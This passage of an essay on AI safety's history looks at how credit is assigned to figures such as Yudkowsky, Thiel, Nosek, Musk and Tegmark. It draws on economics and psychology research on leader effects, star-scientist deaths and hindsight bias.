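# Survivorship bias and hindsight in accounts of AI safety's leading figures

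## What a great-person account claims and how it can be tested

A great-person account explains an outcome mainly by the qualities and acts of one or a few named people. People usually tell the history of AI safety this way. The field, which is young and was small for most of its history, works to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems through research, institution-building and advocacy. A common short version of its history begins in 2000, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American of twenty, saw that a machine cleverer than its makers could be dangerous and founded an institute to deal with the problem. In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the worry in a book, *Superintelligence*. Elon Musk became alarmed and in 2015 helped to set up OpenAI, a laboratory that would build the technology responsibly. Seven years later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the worry became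 widespread. In this version, each step has a hero whose actions lead to the next.

A fuller chronology includes many more people and organisations. According to the online *Timeline of AI safety*, Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000 with the stated purpose of creating a friendly, self-improving AI, and its mission later became reducing the risk from an unfriendly one. The Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, followed in 2005. Two technology investors, Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, paid for much of the early work. Bostrom's book came out in 2014, the same year that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, was founded. In 2015 there was a conference in Puerto Rico and an open letter on AI, and OpenAI was founded with the support of Musk and Sam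 Altman. From 2016 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy gave the field growing sums, including $30 million for OpenAI in 2017. Around the end of 2020 a group left OpenAI, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, who founded the rival laboratory Anthropic with several of the others. Within about a year of ChatGPT's release in late 2022, there had been public calls for a pause in AI development, a declaration at Bletchley Park in England had 28 signatories, and Britain and the United States had set up government AI safety institutes.

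The short version leaves out two of the Singularity Institute's three founders, so readers can't use it to judge whether those two mattered as much as Yudkowsky did. The long list is also selective. Its compilers say that for the years from 2000 on, they concentrated on commentary that was relatively notable or that changed the conversation in particular communities.

### The old dispute about great men

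In the nineteenth century, the Scottish writer Thomas Carlyle summed up the great-man view: "the history of the world is but the biography of great men" (quoted in *Leadership or luck?*, Berry and Fowler, 2021). The English philosopher Herbert Spencer replied in *The Study of Sociology* (1873) that a society has to make the great man before he can remake it. The great man's language, knowledge, tools and followers all come from people who lived earlier or live around him.

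Spencer's reply is a good explanation of where remarkable people come from, but Carlyle's claim was about what they change once they are there. A society that produced one Napoleon did not necessarily have someone else who could have taken his place. Spencer's point implies that individuals hardly matter only if somebody else would have stepped in at about the same time and done about the same thing. That is sometimes true, but it needs evidence in each case.

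The British historian Herbert Butterfield raised a different objection in *The Whig Interpretation of History* (1931). He complained that historians of English liberty started from the liberty they enjoyed and worked backwards, sorting historical figures into those who had helped it along and those who had hindered it. The winners then got credit for intending results that had come out of their struggle with the losers. A history of AI safety that starts from ChatGPT and looks back for the people who led up to it runs the same risk.

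*Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) describes three views of how much leaders shape history. Tolstoy held that no individual controls historic events and that "historic figures" are labels people attach to them afterwards. Marx allowed leaders some freedom, but only to choose among options that history had set. The sociologist Max Weber held a middle position. He thought individuals can matter a great deal where bureaucracy and custom do not constrain them, and much less elsewhere. Weber's view is more useful than the other two because researchers can test it.

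Part of the disagreement is over what "great-man theory" means. It can mean that large changes always, or nearly always, come from exceptional individuals, which few historians outside military history would now accept. It can also mean that some individuals have made a very large difference, which can be true even if the first claim is false.

### Four claims in one story

The modest version is still too vague to test because a story about a founder usually contains at least four claims: that the founder was present, was necessary, deserves a certain share of the credit, and had traits worth looking for in others. A hypothetical case shows how these claims differ.

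Suppose a rich man agrees over dinner to pay for a new safety laboratory, and Anna is at the table. She says little, and he had read the plan on his flight and decided before the meal began. Anna was not necessary to the laboratory's opening, because it would have opened even if she had stayed home.

Ben had introduced the rich man to Chloe, who wrote the plan, and to Dev, the only person the rich man would trust to run the laboratory. If any one of the three had been missing, there would have been no laboratory. A person's but-for impact, also called counterfactual impact, is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without that person. Each of the three has a but-for impact of an entire laboratory, so their impacts add up to three laboratories, although only one exists. Shares of credit, however, divide a single result and must add up to 100%. If the three were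 equally indispensable, a rule that treats them alike gives each a third. Ben was therefore necessary, but he is wrong when he says years later that the laboratory was mostly his doing.

Chloe deserves her third of the credit. She left university without a degree, and a foundation that has heard her story starts to look for brilliant dropouts. But the foundation has never counted the dropouts whose plans nobody funded, or the graduates whose plans worked. Her missing degree may have had nothing to do with her success.

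The claims also don't always depend on one another, since a person can deserve credit without having been necessary. Suppose a second rich person would have funded the laboratory if the first had refused. Then the first was not necessary, and his but-for impact on the laboratory's existence is nil, but it would be odd to give him no credit for paying. In arguments about who founded OpenAI, a subject on which Musk has testified under oath, people easily confuse presence, necessity and credit. Readers of a list of founders, such as the one by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, can just as easily go from giving people credit to inferring their traits.

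Some common errors of judgement contribute to the slide. Salience is how readily a person or event comes to mind or catches attention, regardless of how much it caused. It makes the person everyone remembers from the dinner look like the one who brought the laboratory about. Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an outcome, once it is known, as more foreseeable than it was, which makes a lucky guess look like foresight. Overclaiming means claiming more of a joint result than one contributed. If the members' claimed shares add up to more than 100%, at least one of them is overclaiming, but the sum doesn't show which. Survivorship bias is the error of drawing conclusions only from cases that lasted or succeeded, because the others are out of sight. The foundation looking for dropouts makes this error. To avoid it, the foundation would need an entry cohort, meaning everyone who started or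 applied at a given time, listed before anyone knows who succeeded.

### What happens when a national leader dies

Of the four claims, necessity is the one researchers have come closest to testing by experiment. Such an experiment would remove a person at random, leave everything else alone and see what changes, but nobody can do this on purpose. Comparing the years before and after a change of leader does not work, because whatever caused the change often affects the result too. Voters tend to keep American presidents in booms and drop them in recessions, and coups are rarer where growth is high. A new leader may then appear to have caused a recovery that was coming anyway.

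Jones and Olken got around this difficulty by studying leaders who died in office. Among 1,108 national leaders from 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, they found 105 such deaths. They excluded 28 assassinations, which may be more likely when a country is in trouble, and kept the deaths from illness and accident. Fifty-seven of these had usable growth figures for the periods before and after the death. The timing of these deaths is as good as random because it doesn't depend on the state of the economy. Jones and Olken also checked this and found that growth in the preceding years did not predict the deaths.

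For each death, they compared average growth in the five years before with average growth in the five years after, leaving out the year of the death. Growth varies anyway, so they tested whether it changed more around a death than it normally does in that country. Their statistic, J, is the average across deaths of the squared change in growth divided by the squared change expected from chance alone. If leaders make no difference, J should be close to 1, and it was 1.312.

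The gain in annual growth from a leader who is one standard deviation better is θ = σ√((J − 1)/T), where σ is the usual year-to-year spread of growth (about 6 percentage points) and T is the length of the window (five years). This gives roughly 1.5 percentage points a year, which makes an economy about 16% larger after ten years, a very large effect for one person. The formula assumes that a successor's quality is unrelated to the predecessor's. If successors tend to resemble their predecessors, the true figure is higher.

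The average change in growth across all the deaths was almost exactly zero, because some deaths came before a recovery and others before a decline. Squaring the changes stops them from cancelling out. In these data, China grew by 1.7% a year under Mao and by 5.9% a year after him. In many of the 57 cases, growth hardly changed.

The effect also depended on the type of regime. Jones and Olken estimated θ at 2.1 percentage points for autocrats and detected no effect for leaders of democracies. Among autocrats, the effect was strongest where no political party or legislature could constrain them, roughly as Weber would have expected.

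Later critics have questioned both the method and the conclusions people draw from it. Berry and Fowler point out that the analysis rests on 57 changes of leader, and that a sudden death may itself do damage, whoever comes next. They cite a later analysis in which growth averaged 0.2 percentage points a year lower in the five years after an unexpected change of leader. In their simulations, this kind of disruption was enough to produce false leader effects in the Jones and Olken test. Jones and Olken had tried to guard against this by starting the "after" period one or two years later, and the results generally held, but that check would miss a longer disruption.

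Berry and Fowler then built a test that uses all leaders and all years. They measured how much of the variation in an outcome could be explained by who was in charge at the time. Then they shuffled the order of the leaders many times, keeping the length of each one's tenure, and checked whether the real order fit better than the shuffled ones. They also found that national leaders affect growth, and more so in autocracies, so the central finding held up when its critics used a different method. American governors affected crime and state budgets but not general prosperity. Berry and Fowler found no comparable influence for mayors and little sign that chief executives changed how their firms performed, but they found clear effects for sports coaches.

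When the terms of American mayors were shuffled at random, so that no mayor could have caused anything, the list of mayors still "explained" 61% of the variation in employment on average. This happens because cities differ and trends last for years, so whoever holds office during a good stretch gets a good record. A field could likewise flourish under someone who did little to cause it.

Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, accepted that leaders matter in general and tried to work out which ones did. Of 650 leaders with at least three years in office and complete growth data, only about 45 had an effect on growth that was distinguishable from zero. Average growth during a leader's time in power was so noisy a measure that it did worse than assuming all leaders were equally good. The 45 included some famous leaders but left out many others, and the one with the most significant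 negative effect was Raoul Cédras of Haiti, who is little remembered. So even in hindsight and with decades of annual data, there can be good evidence that leaders matter in general but little basis for saying whether a particular leader did.

### What happens when a star scientist dies

Scientists are a closer comparison than heads of state for people who write papers and start institutes, and economists have used the same method to study them. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010), in *Superstar Extinction*, followed people who had written papers with any of 112 eminent life scientists who died early and unexpectedly. After the deaths, the co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8% and stayed down.

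Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in the working-paper version, studied 5,267 co-authors of stars who died. They matched 96% of them with a scientist of similar career age and output who had worked with a star who did not die. The decline took three or four years to become clear and showed no recovery. If stars mainly helped their co-authors get grants, the co-authors of stars who sat on funding panels should have lost more, but they did not. Co-authors who worked on topics close to the star's did lose more. The paper cautiously concludes that the co-authors had lost a source of ideas.

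The drop in co-authors' output seems to support Carlyle, but co-authors are only part of a field. Nine years later, *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) followed subfields instead of people. It studied 452 stars who had died while still active, using an algorithm that groups papers by topic to identify 3,076 narrow subfields in which they had worked, and compared these with similar subfields around living stars. After a death, the star's former collaborators published 20.7% less in the subfield. This is a larger drop than in the earlier study, but it covers only papers within the subfield, not everything the collaborators wrote. Scientists who had never worked with the star published 8.6% more, and within five years this gain offset the loss.

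Most of the newcomers came from outside the subfield. They drew on different and more recent literature, and their papers were disproportionately likely to be among the most cited. As far as Azoulay and colleagues could tell, they did not overturn what the star had taught. Few of the stars had been in a position to block outsiders through grant review or journal editing. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on a panel that judged grant applications, and only three edited a journal. The presence of such a prominent scientist seems to have been enough to discourage outsiders from entering the subfield.

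An estimate of how much a star researcher changed her field depends on which result one measures. Her close colleagues could correctly say that they would have achieved less without her, but her subfield would have produced about as many papers, or slightly more. The people best placed to write her memoir are the colleagues who lost most by her death. The outsiders who stayed away from the subfield while she was alive do not know that their absence was part of her effect on it.

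### One field, one history

AI safety offers very little evidence by comparison. It has few leading figures, only one course of events to study, and no annual measure, like economic growth, of whether the world has become safer. Its leading figures also rarely change positions at random. The group that left OpenAI for Anthropic chose to go, and the failed attempt to remove Altman from OpenAI in late 2023 grew out of a conflict inside the company. Comparing outcomes before and after such events would have the same problem as comparing presidents.

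Berry and Fowler give the example of an organisation that has two leaders over three years, one serving for two years and the other for one. They could have served in only two orders, so the real order has an even chance of fitting the results better by luck alone. If the leaders serve for equal lengths of time, both orders fit equally well and the test can't tell them apart. An institute with one founder and one successor provides little more information than this example.

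The two bodies of evidence from other fields suggest different answers for AI safety. A young organisation with a strong-willed founder and a weak board resembles an autocracy without a legislature, where individuals mattered most, but a small research area around one famous thinker is more like the subfields that did as well or better after losing their star. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying their results to sciences where collaboration is structured differently, and AI safety differs more than most fields because it combines research with advocacy and fundraising.

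The remaining method is to examine individual cases. The best evidence is usually a contemporaneous record, such as an email, minutes or a dated post, written before the outcome was known. An insider account, such as a memoir, interview or testimony, can supply motives and private conversations that no document records, but the person giving it already knows how things turned out. Sometimes it also helps to look for people who reached the same idea independently. In 2004 the legal scholar Richard Posner discussed the dangers of artificial general intelligence at some length in his book *Catastrophe*. The *Timeline of AI safety* quotes a later judgment from the Singularity Institute, by then under a new name, that his analysis appeared to be independent of Bostrom and Yudkowsky. This is modest evidence that the argument would have surfaced without them, but not that somebody else would have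 spent the next ten years building an institute around it.

Finding no measurable difference between leaders does not show that anyone could do the job. Berry and Fowler note that if elections or hiring select only capable people, those people will perform similarly and the test will detect no difference, even though someone picked at random might have been a disaster. Similarly, evidence that an AI safety founder had one or two possible substitutes would not show that the founder did not matter.

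## The introduction that preceded DeepMind's first funding

On 3 February 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that in his opinion Eliezer Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a machine that could do roughly any intellectual work a person can. Smoking Robot's newsletter item *What The Hell Is This Photo Sam Altman Posted* (2023) reproduces Altman's reasons, which were that Yudkowsky had got "many of us" interested in AGI, had helped the London laboratory DeepMind get funded when few people took AGI seriously, and had been "critical in the decision to start openai".

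Yudkowsky could only take this compliment as an accusation, because he had spent years warning that AGI would probably kill everyone, and the head of the leading AI company was thanking him for bringing it closer. Altman added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for it. In December 2022 Yudkowsky had written that, as far as he could remember, he had never met Altman, and Smoking Robot read the February post as part of a public quarrel. A teasing post can still be true, but someone trying to score a point has a reason to exaggerate, and "more than anyone else" may well be an exaggeration.

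Altman was also a better witness for some of his reasons than for others. He knew firsthand what had interested him in AGI and how OpenAI began, but he had no part in DeepMind's first funding in 2010, when he was running a start-up that let people share their phone's location. He probably heard about the deal later from Peter Thiel, the investor behind it. *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025) describes conversations between Thiel and Altman about DeepMind's progress.

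### From a conference to Thiel's house

Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and game designer with a doctorate in neuroscience, founded DeepMind in 2010 with Mustafa Suleyman, who had worked in social policy, and Shane Legg, who had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence. The fullest account of how they found an investor is *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a biography of Hassabis by the journalist Sebastian Mallaby. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*, the book draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis and on interviews with rivals, mentors, business partners and an estranged co-founder. Mallaby first proposed the book to Hassabis in November 2022, so Hassabis was recalling events at least twelve years old and knew how well they had turned out.

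Legg, unlike Hassabis, already knew the small circle of people who took superintelligence seriously. In August 2010 the two went to the Singularity Summit in San Francisco, the annual conference of Yudkowsky's institute. According to the blog Millicosm's review of Mallaby's biography, Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky there, and Yudkowsky introduced the pair to Thiel. The review is retelling the biography, so it isn't independent evidence. Hagey, who was writing mainly about Altman, also credits Yudkowsky with connecting DeepMind to Thiel, and adds that Yudkowsky had inspired one of DeepMind's founders.

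In Hassabis's own version, which Business Insider relays from *The New York Times*, he went to a party at Thiel's home planning to win him over through chess. He told Thiel that the best players understand the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, although the two pieces count as equal in value. "I was preparing for that meeting for a year," Hassabis said. Thiel was interested enough to meet him, Legg and Suleyman the next day, and later invested about $2.25 million.

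Mallaby told nearly the same story at an event in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series*. In that version, which does not mention Yudkowsky, Hassabis meets Thiel at the conference, talks about bishops and knights, gets his invitation and raises $2 million for half the company.

The versions are compatible, since Yudkowsky could have made the introduction and Hassabis could then have used his minute of Thiel's attention to talk about chess. But they differ greatly on how much the introduction mattered. If Hassabis had spent a year preparing to meet Thiel, he had chosen him long before Yudkowsky got involved, and would presumably have tried other ways of reaching him. The year of preparation is also the sort of detail that makes a better story after a success, and a founder whose clever opening had failed would have little reason to tell a newspaper about it.

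Mallaby's book reports that Yudkowsky's endorsement meant a lot to Thiel, which is one reason to take Yudkowsky's part more seriously. An endorsement is worth more than an introduction because it requires expertise, and few people in 2010 could tell an investor whether a plan to build AGI was worth his time. Thiel had been giving money to Yudkowsky's institute for years and had some reason to trust his opinion on AGI, if not on business.

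### How Founders Fund came to invest

The money came through Thiel's venture capital firm, Founders Fund. In *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis*, an interview with the podcaster Ferriss, Mallaby said DeepMind's keenest supporter at the firm was Luke Nosek rather than Thiel. He called Nosek, a partner who had been an early member of the PayPal team, the enthusiast "who got Founders Fund across the line". Nosek had already pushed the firm to put more and more money into Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, and was looking for the next Musk. As Mallaby tells it, Thiel was interested but kept his distance, and the partners disliked the idea of a company in London. Nosek offered to fly over for the board meetings.

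The firm needed only one enthusiastic partner to make an investment. Most venture partnerships vote, and a few doubters can block a proposal. Thiel thought voting produced portfolios of companies nobody objected to, and that the large profits came from the improbable ones. According to a passage of the biography that Ferriss read out, he therefore let partners follow their own convictions. An AGI company with no product would have struggled at a firm that voted. Though it makes a less interesting story, the rule that let Nosek commit himself may have mattered as much to DeepMind as anything anyone said at the party.

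Mallaby told Ferriss that the first investment was $2 million at a valuation of $4 million. The price is useful evidence because the parties set it before anyone knew what the company would become. Founders with a rival offer do not usually sell half their company for $2 million, so the price supports Mallaby's remark at the Council on Foreign Relations that there was "no plan B" and nobody else crazy enough to invest. It shows that willing investors were scarce, but it offers little evidence about whether introductions to Thiel were scarce too.

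Popular accounts tend to suggest that DeepMind's later investors joined earlier than they did. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is often named alongside Thiel as a funder of DeepMind, but his fund joined in the second and third rounds, not the first. It ended up with about 1% of the company.

The accounts of how Thiel's support ended are harder to reconcile, although all of them go back to Mallaby. *Book review*, a review of the biography on GreaterWrong, says Thiel had given up on further investment by late 2012 because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. Mallaby told Ferriss that the partners asked tougher questions as the sums grew, and that Founders Fund withdrew at the last minute from leading the third round but still put money in. When the moderator at the Council on Foreign Relations asked whether the partners had eventually stopped investing, Mallaby simply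 agreed. Thiel may have lost interest while his firm kept investing a smaller share, which would make all three accounts roughly right. But a researcher who had only the third would wrongly conclude that the firm had withdrawn completely.

Mallaby said at the Council on Foreign Relations that Musk and Hassabis met because Thiel had funded them both. Musk explained that people could escape to Mars if something went wrong on Earth, and Hassabis replied that his AI could build its own rocket and follow them. After a long silence, Musk said that he wanted to do AI too. He bought a small stake in DeepMind and boasted of it to Larry Page, Google's co-founder, which according to the Millicosm *Book Review* is how Google noticed the company. Google bought DeepMind in early 2014 for about $650 million. Musk, who had tried to buy it himself, later helped start OpenAI.

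### The person the observer faces

Mallaby has told the funding story with Thiel as the man who took the risk and with Nosek as the man who made it happen, depending on what he was asked. At the Council on Foreign Relations, the moderator asked where DeepMind's capital had come from. Ferriss, who lives near Nosek and had once invested in Founders Fund, asked how Nosek fitted into the story, and later said that Nosek deserved far more credit than he got. Altman's subject was Yudkowsky, so he credited Yudkowsky with getting DeepMind funded. They could credit different men without inventing anything because each account described what followed from one person in a chain.

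The psychologists Shelley Taylor and Susan Fiske produced this effect in a laboratory and described it in *Point of View and Perceptions of Causality* (1975). They had two students hold a conversation to get acquainted. Both students were working for the experimenters and followed a script. Six observers sat around them. Two faced the first student, two faced the second, and two sat at the sides, where they could see both equally well. Afterwards all six rated how far each student had led the conversation and determined its topics.

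All the observers heard the same words, but they attributed a larger causal role to the student they faced. Those facing the first student rated his role at about 20 points and his partner's at about 16. Those facing the partner rated the first student at 12 and the partner at about 21. Those watching from the sides rated both at about 17.

A biographer who talks to Hassabis for thirty hours is in a similar position to the observers who sat facing one of the two students, but he could still be right. If that student really had run the conversation, the observers facing him would have been right, and the observers at the sides would have agreed with them. The experiment gives a reason to ask how the story looks from other positions, but it can't show who mattered in a real case. It also involved strangers judging a short conversation, whereas Mallaby had years and many witnesses to help him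 correct a first impression.

The size of the outcome also distorts credit. In *The Romance of Leadership* (1985), James Meindl, Sanford Ehrlich and Janet Dukerich examined *Wall Street Journal* headlines about 34 large American firms from 1972 to 1982. In years when business was going well, more of the headlines were about the firms' leaders. Good leaders could have been producing the good years, so the researchers also ran experiments. Students read short descriptions of a company's results, which ranged from slight to extreme, with little information about what had produced them. They then judged how far the leader was responsible. They saw the leader as a more important cause when the gain or loss was large. They seem to have felt that a big result needed a big cause, and to have chosen the leader because the descriptions suggested few others.

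Yudkowsky never led DeepMind, so this applies to him only by close analogy. In the autumn of 2010, his introduction had helped three unknown founders raise a modest sum for a company without a product, and nobody had any reason to write about it. The introduction became part of AI history because of Hassabis and his colleagues' later work on Atari games, a Go match and the sale of the company to Google.

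Salience has not necessarily inflated Yudkowsky's part, though. He is missing from Hassabis's chess story and from Mallaby's talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, which focus entirely on the famous investor and the brilliant founder. He gets attention mainly from people who already follow him or want to tease him. A reader who knew DeepMind's history only from the business press would probably give him too little credit.

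### Whether one introduction was enough

A company can owe its existence to a single introduction, so the smallness of the act is no argument against Altman. But this introduction was necessary only if three things are true: Hassabis and Legg would have failed to reach Thiel by another route while they still needed him, Thiel and Nosek would have turned them down without Yudkowsky's word, and no other investor would have stepped in before the founders gave up.

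The first of these is doubtful. Hassabis and Legg both spoke at the Summit that year, Thiel was one of its backers, and Hassabis had come to California to meet him. After a year's preparation, the two speakers had a fair chance of speaking briefly with their host even without Yudkowsky. A guest list or an invitation from August 2010 would help show whether the founders were invited to the house before they met Yudkowsky or because he asked.

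The endorsement is a better candidate. Good evidence that it was necessary would be a 2010 email in which Thiel or Nosek asked Yudkowsky about the founders or cited his opinion as a reason to invest, preferably with a sign that they had been about to refuse. A memory that his word "meant a lot" is weaker evidence, since an investor can value an opinion that confirms what he already wanted to do. The rest of Mallaby's account gives Thiel and Nosek plenty of other reasons to invest. Thiel liked bets that other investors found absurd, and he told Mallaby that missionary founders have one thing they need to do, which for Hassabis was to build AGI. Nosek, in Mallaby's words, simply fell in love with Hassabis.

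"No plan B" may slightly overstate the lack of other investors. According to one of the passages Ferriss read aloud, the closest Hassabis had come to landing a real investor was David Gammon, an eccentric financier who saw "a deeply religious aspect to AGI". So at least one other person with money was tempted. Another recollection of the party would help us judge Yudkowsky's counterfactual impact less than knowing how much Gammon might have offered and when, which investors had already refused, and roughly how long the founders could have gone on without pay.

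On this evidence, the introduction looks replaceable, the endorsement may or may not have been, and Founders Fund's willingness to invest was the hardest thing to find elsewhere. Yudkowsky may have contributed to that willingness over a longer period. According to Hagey, he had a profound influence on Thiel's early investments in AI. His institute also ran the Summit, the conference where the founders met Thiel, though he shares credit for that with Michael Vassar, who was the institute's president by then, and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who had helped to start the conference. If Thiel was one of very few investors in 2010 who would listen to a pitch for AGI, some of the credit belongs to the people who had been talking to him about it for years. This is a better argument for Altman's claim than the scene at the party, but it is harder to test because it doesn't depend on a single event that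 one can imagine removing. Thiel also reportedly complained in 2012 that DeepMind had become too mainstream, which suggests that the idea's unpopularity attracted him at least as much as Yudkowsky's views did.

Some people have imagined the history without him. In one version, there is no DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, large language models arrive years later as dull office software inside the big cloud companies, and hardly anyone worries about catastrophe until it is probably too late. A critic replied that the world of 2025 would have looked much the same, with progress perhaps six months to a year behind and less attention to safety. The critic argued that Deep Blue, science fiction and Kurzweil had already spread the idea of thinking machines, and that other people would have brought founders and funders together.

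The story is not evidence, as its author says plainly, and the critic's estimate is also a guess. Still, in both, AI develops more slowly without Yudkowsky, which is a weak form of Altman's claim. Supporting "more than anyone else" would require working out, with the same care, what would have happened without Nosek, or without the researchers who made neural networks work.

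## The 2015 Puerto Rico conference as its organiser tells it

Over the first weekend of January 2015, nearly eighty AI researchers, economists, lawyers, philosophers and company founders met in San Juan, Puerto Rico, to discuss where AI was heading. By the end of the month, almost all of them had signed an open letter calling for research on AI safety, Elon Musk had given $10 million for such research, and the organisers had invited researchers around the world to apply for the money. People often say that AI safety became respectable at this meeting. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, which had helped to pay for the meeting, called it a "landmark" two years later (CSER, 2017).

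The fullest account of the conference is by Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who helped organise it, in the last chapter of *Life 3.0* (2017). He tells the story from his seat on the flight home from a second conference, in January 2017, when he felt more optimistic about the future than he had in a long time.

### The story in *Life 3.0*

Tegmark begins with his New Year's resolution for 2014, which was to stop complaining about anything unless he had thought seriously about what he could do about it himself. That January he and his wife, Meia Chita-Tegmark, planned a non-profit to steer powerful technologies, and over dinner they persuaded an old friend, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, to join them. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder, promised up to $100,000 a year within an hour on a video call. Viktoriya Krakovna, a Harvard graduate student, completed the team. They called it the Future of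 Life Institute and spent most of the year preparing a conference to move leading AI researchers "from worrying to working".

In August 2014, Musk recommended Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter and added that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Tegmark got in touch, and within weeks Musk had agreed to join the institute's advisory board, attend the conference and perhaps pay for research. On 27 December, he told Tegmark by phone that he didn't think a safety programme would work. He said it might create a false sense of security and let reckless researchers carry on while paying lip service to safety. They argued until the call dropped. Musk then sent an email offering $5 million over three years, and added that maybe it should be $10 million.

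Tegmark's account reaches its climax on the evening of 4 January. Musk's rocket company was two days from an important launch and wanted no competing headlines, so shortly before the session it looked as if he would have to keep quiet about his gift. Aguirre pointed out that the AI researchers didn't want headlines either, and Musk announced the gift without naming a sum. In Tegmark's telling, AI safety then became mainstream in four steps: the conference, the open letter (which collected more than 8,000 signatures), the gift and the grants it paid for, and two years of papers and workshops. He writes that persistent people had tried for many years to interest AI researchers in safety, "but now things really took off".

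### What the documents from 2015 add

Most of Tegmark's facts are accurate. In March 2015, Tegmark's *AI grant results* (2015) reported about 300 applications for a total of about $100 million, and he gave the same figures in the book. He remembers Richard Mallah, one of the local organisers, on stage with Musk that Sunday, but the programme in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists Mallah on a morning panel and Tallinn in Musk's session. The organisers may have changed the panel at the last minute.

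The conference programme was broader than Tegmark's chapter suggests. The organisers set aside three hours each for jobs and the economy, for when human-level AI might arrive, for the "intelligence explosion" that could follow if machines began to improve themselves, and for law and ethics, including who is liable when a driverless car goes wrong. Tegmark dwells on the intelligence explosion session because Musk spoke there. The open letter was also broad. It called for research to make AI systems robust and beneficial, and by Tegmark's own account its most alarming word was "pitfalls". A professor could sign it because she worked on driverless cars and still think superintelligence was nonsense. The signatures are therefore good evidence that it had become respectable to want AI to behave well, but weaker evidence that the same was true of worrying about catastrophe.

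Tegmark quotes an enthusiastic email from Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell, to illustrate how the meeting made researchers comfortable with the topic. But Selman was already comfortable with it. He was on the organising committee, and years earlier he and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft had chaired a panel on the long-term future of AI for the field's main American association. Tegmark also recalls phoning many AI researchers to get enough of them to attract the rest. This was sensible organising, but it means the "remarkable consensus" he found was among people he had helped to select.

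The memoir is more informative than the public statements about the order of events. According to the email Tegmark quotes, Musk offered the money a week before anyone arrived. The preparations seem to have won him over, since the documents looked fine, according to the same email. The public statements give the impression that the researchers reached a consensus and that Musk then responded with money. In his announcement of 15 January, reprinted in Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015), Musk pointed to all the leading researchers who had said that AI safety was important and said that he agreed with them. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker, later praised the conference for having led to "a decisive result".

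Musk might have paid for safety research without Tegmark. CSER (2015) described Musk as its own adviser when it welcomed the gift, so he already had ties to another organisation that could have spent the money. But Tegmark and Aguirre had run similar competitions for physics grants for a decade, and they opened this one to applicants a week after the announcement. The gift was also very large for the field. In August 2015 Open Philanthropy put the annual budgets of Yudkowsky's institute and Bostrom's at about $1 million each, so the gift could have funded both for five years. Even if somebody else would eventually have persuaded Musk, getting the money that early may have mattered.

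### Too many causes in one year

The conference followed an unusual year. In January 2014 Google bought DeepMind. In the spring the physicist Stephen Hawking, Tegmark and two others warned in a newspaper article that people were not taking the risks of AI seriously enough. Bostrom's book came out that summer. In October Musk told an audience at MIT that with AI "we are summoning the demon", and in December Hawking told the BBC that AI could end the human race. Meanwhile the technology was improving quickly. Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, had transformed image recognition since 2012, and DeepMind had used it to build a program that learned to play Atari games from the screen.

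Tegmark mentions several of these events, but as part of the lead-up to Puerto Rico. Others gave them more weight. Fortune (2015) introduced its story on the institute's grant winners with the fears of Hawking, Musk and Bill Gates, as did the institute's own press release. An early post about the conference on the forum LessWrong, *Slides online from The Future of AI*, predicted "another extraordinary year" for worries about AI going mainstream. The word "another" suggests that at least one observer, writing before anyone knew how the grants would turn out, thought the change had begun in 2014.

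Working out how much each event contributed would require seeing some of them happen without the others, such as in a year with Bostrom's book and Google's purchase but no conference, and no such year exists. The events also caused one another, since Bostrom's book prompted Musk's tweet and the tweet prompted Tegmark's call. Even a participant who perfectly remembered the order of events and the reasons people gave him could not report what those people would have thought in 2016 without the conference. Tegmark was also far more likely to meet researchers who changed their minds at his conference than those who changed their minds at home, reading Bostrom.

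The closest comparison is Horvitz and Selman's 2009 panel, which brought eminent AI researchers together in California to discuss some of the same questions. In its report, the panel was sceptical about an intelligence explosion but called for more research. No grant programme on the scale of Musk's followed, so a meeting of eminent people was probably not enough on its own. But the 2009 panel also took place without Musk, a bestselling book or a deep learning boom, so we can't tell from this comparison which of them made the difference.

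One smaller effect is easier to trace. According to Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), an official at the National Science Foundation, which funds much American research, contacted the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell partly because of the open letter. Russell then pressed the foundation to include similar language in one of its calls for proposals. A historian could ask Russell and the official whether the letter was the reason for the contact.

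### What people do to their own past

Tegmark writes that he has worried since he was fourteen about technology outrunning human wisdom. His first book, which came out just before he founded the institute, has a chapter on the subject, so he already had the worry by then. Still, psychologists and political scientists have found that people tend to remember their past selves as more like their present selves than they were. In a 1986 study, the political scientist Gregory Markus used a survey that had asked the same Americans for their political views in 1973 and 1982, and had also asked them in 1982 what they had thought in 1973. Their recollections were generally closer to their 1982 views than to the views they had given in 1973.

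People can also remember themselves as more central than they were. The psychologist Ulric Neisser checked this in *John Dean's Memory* (1981). Dean, President Nixon's lawyer during the Watergate scandal, testified to the Senate in June 1973 about his conversations with Nixon in such detail that people called him a human tape recorder. It then came out that Nixon had been taping the conversations, which let Neisser compare Dean's testimony about two of the meetings with the transcripts.

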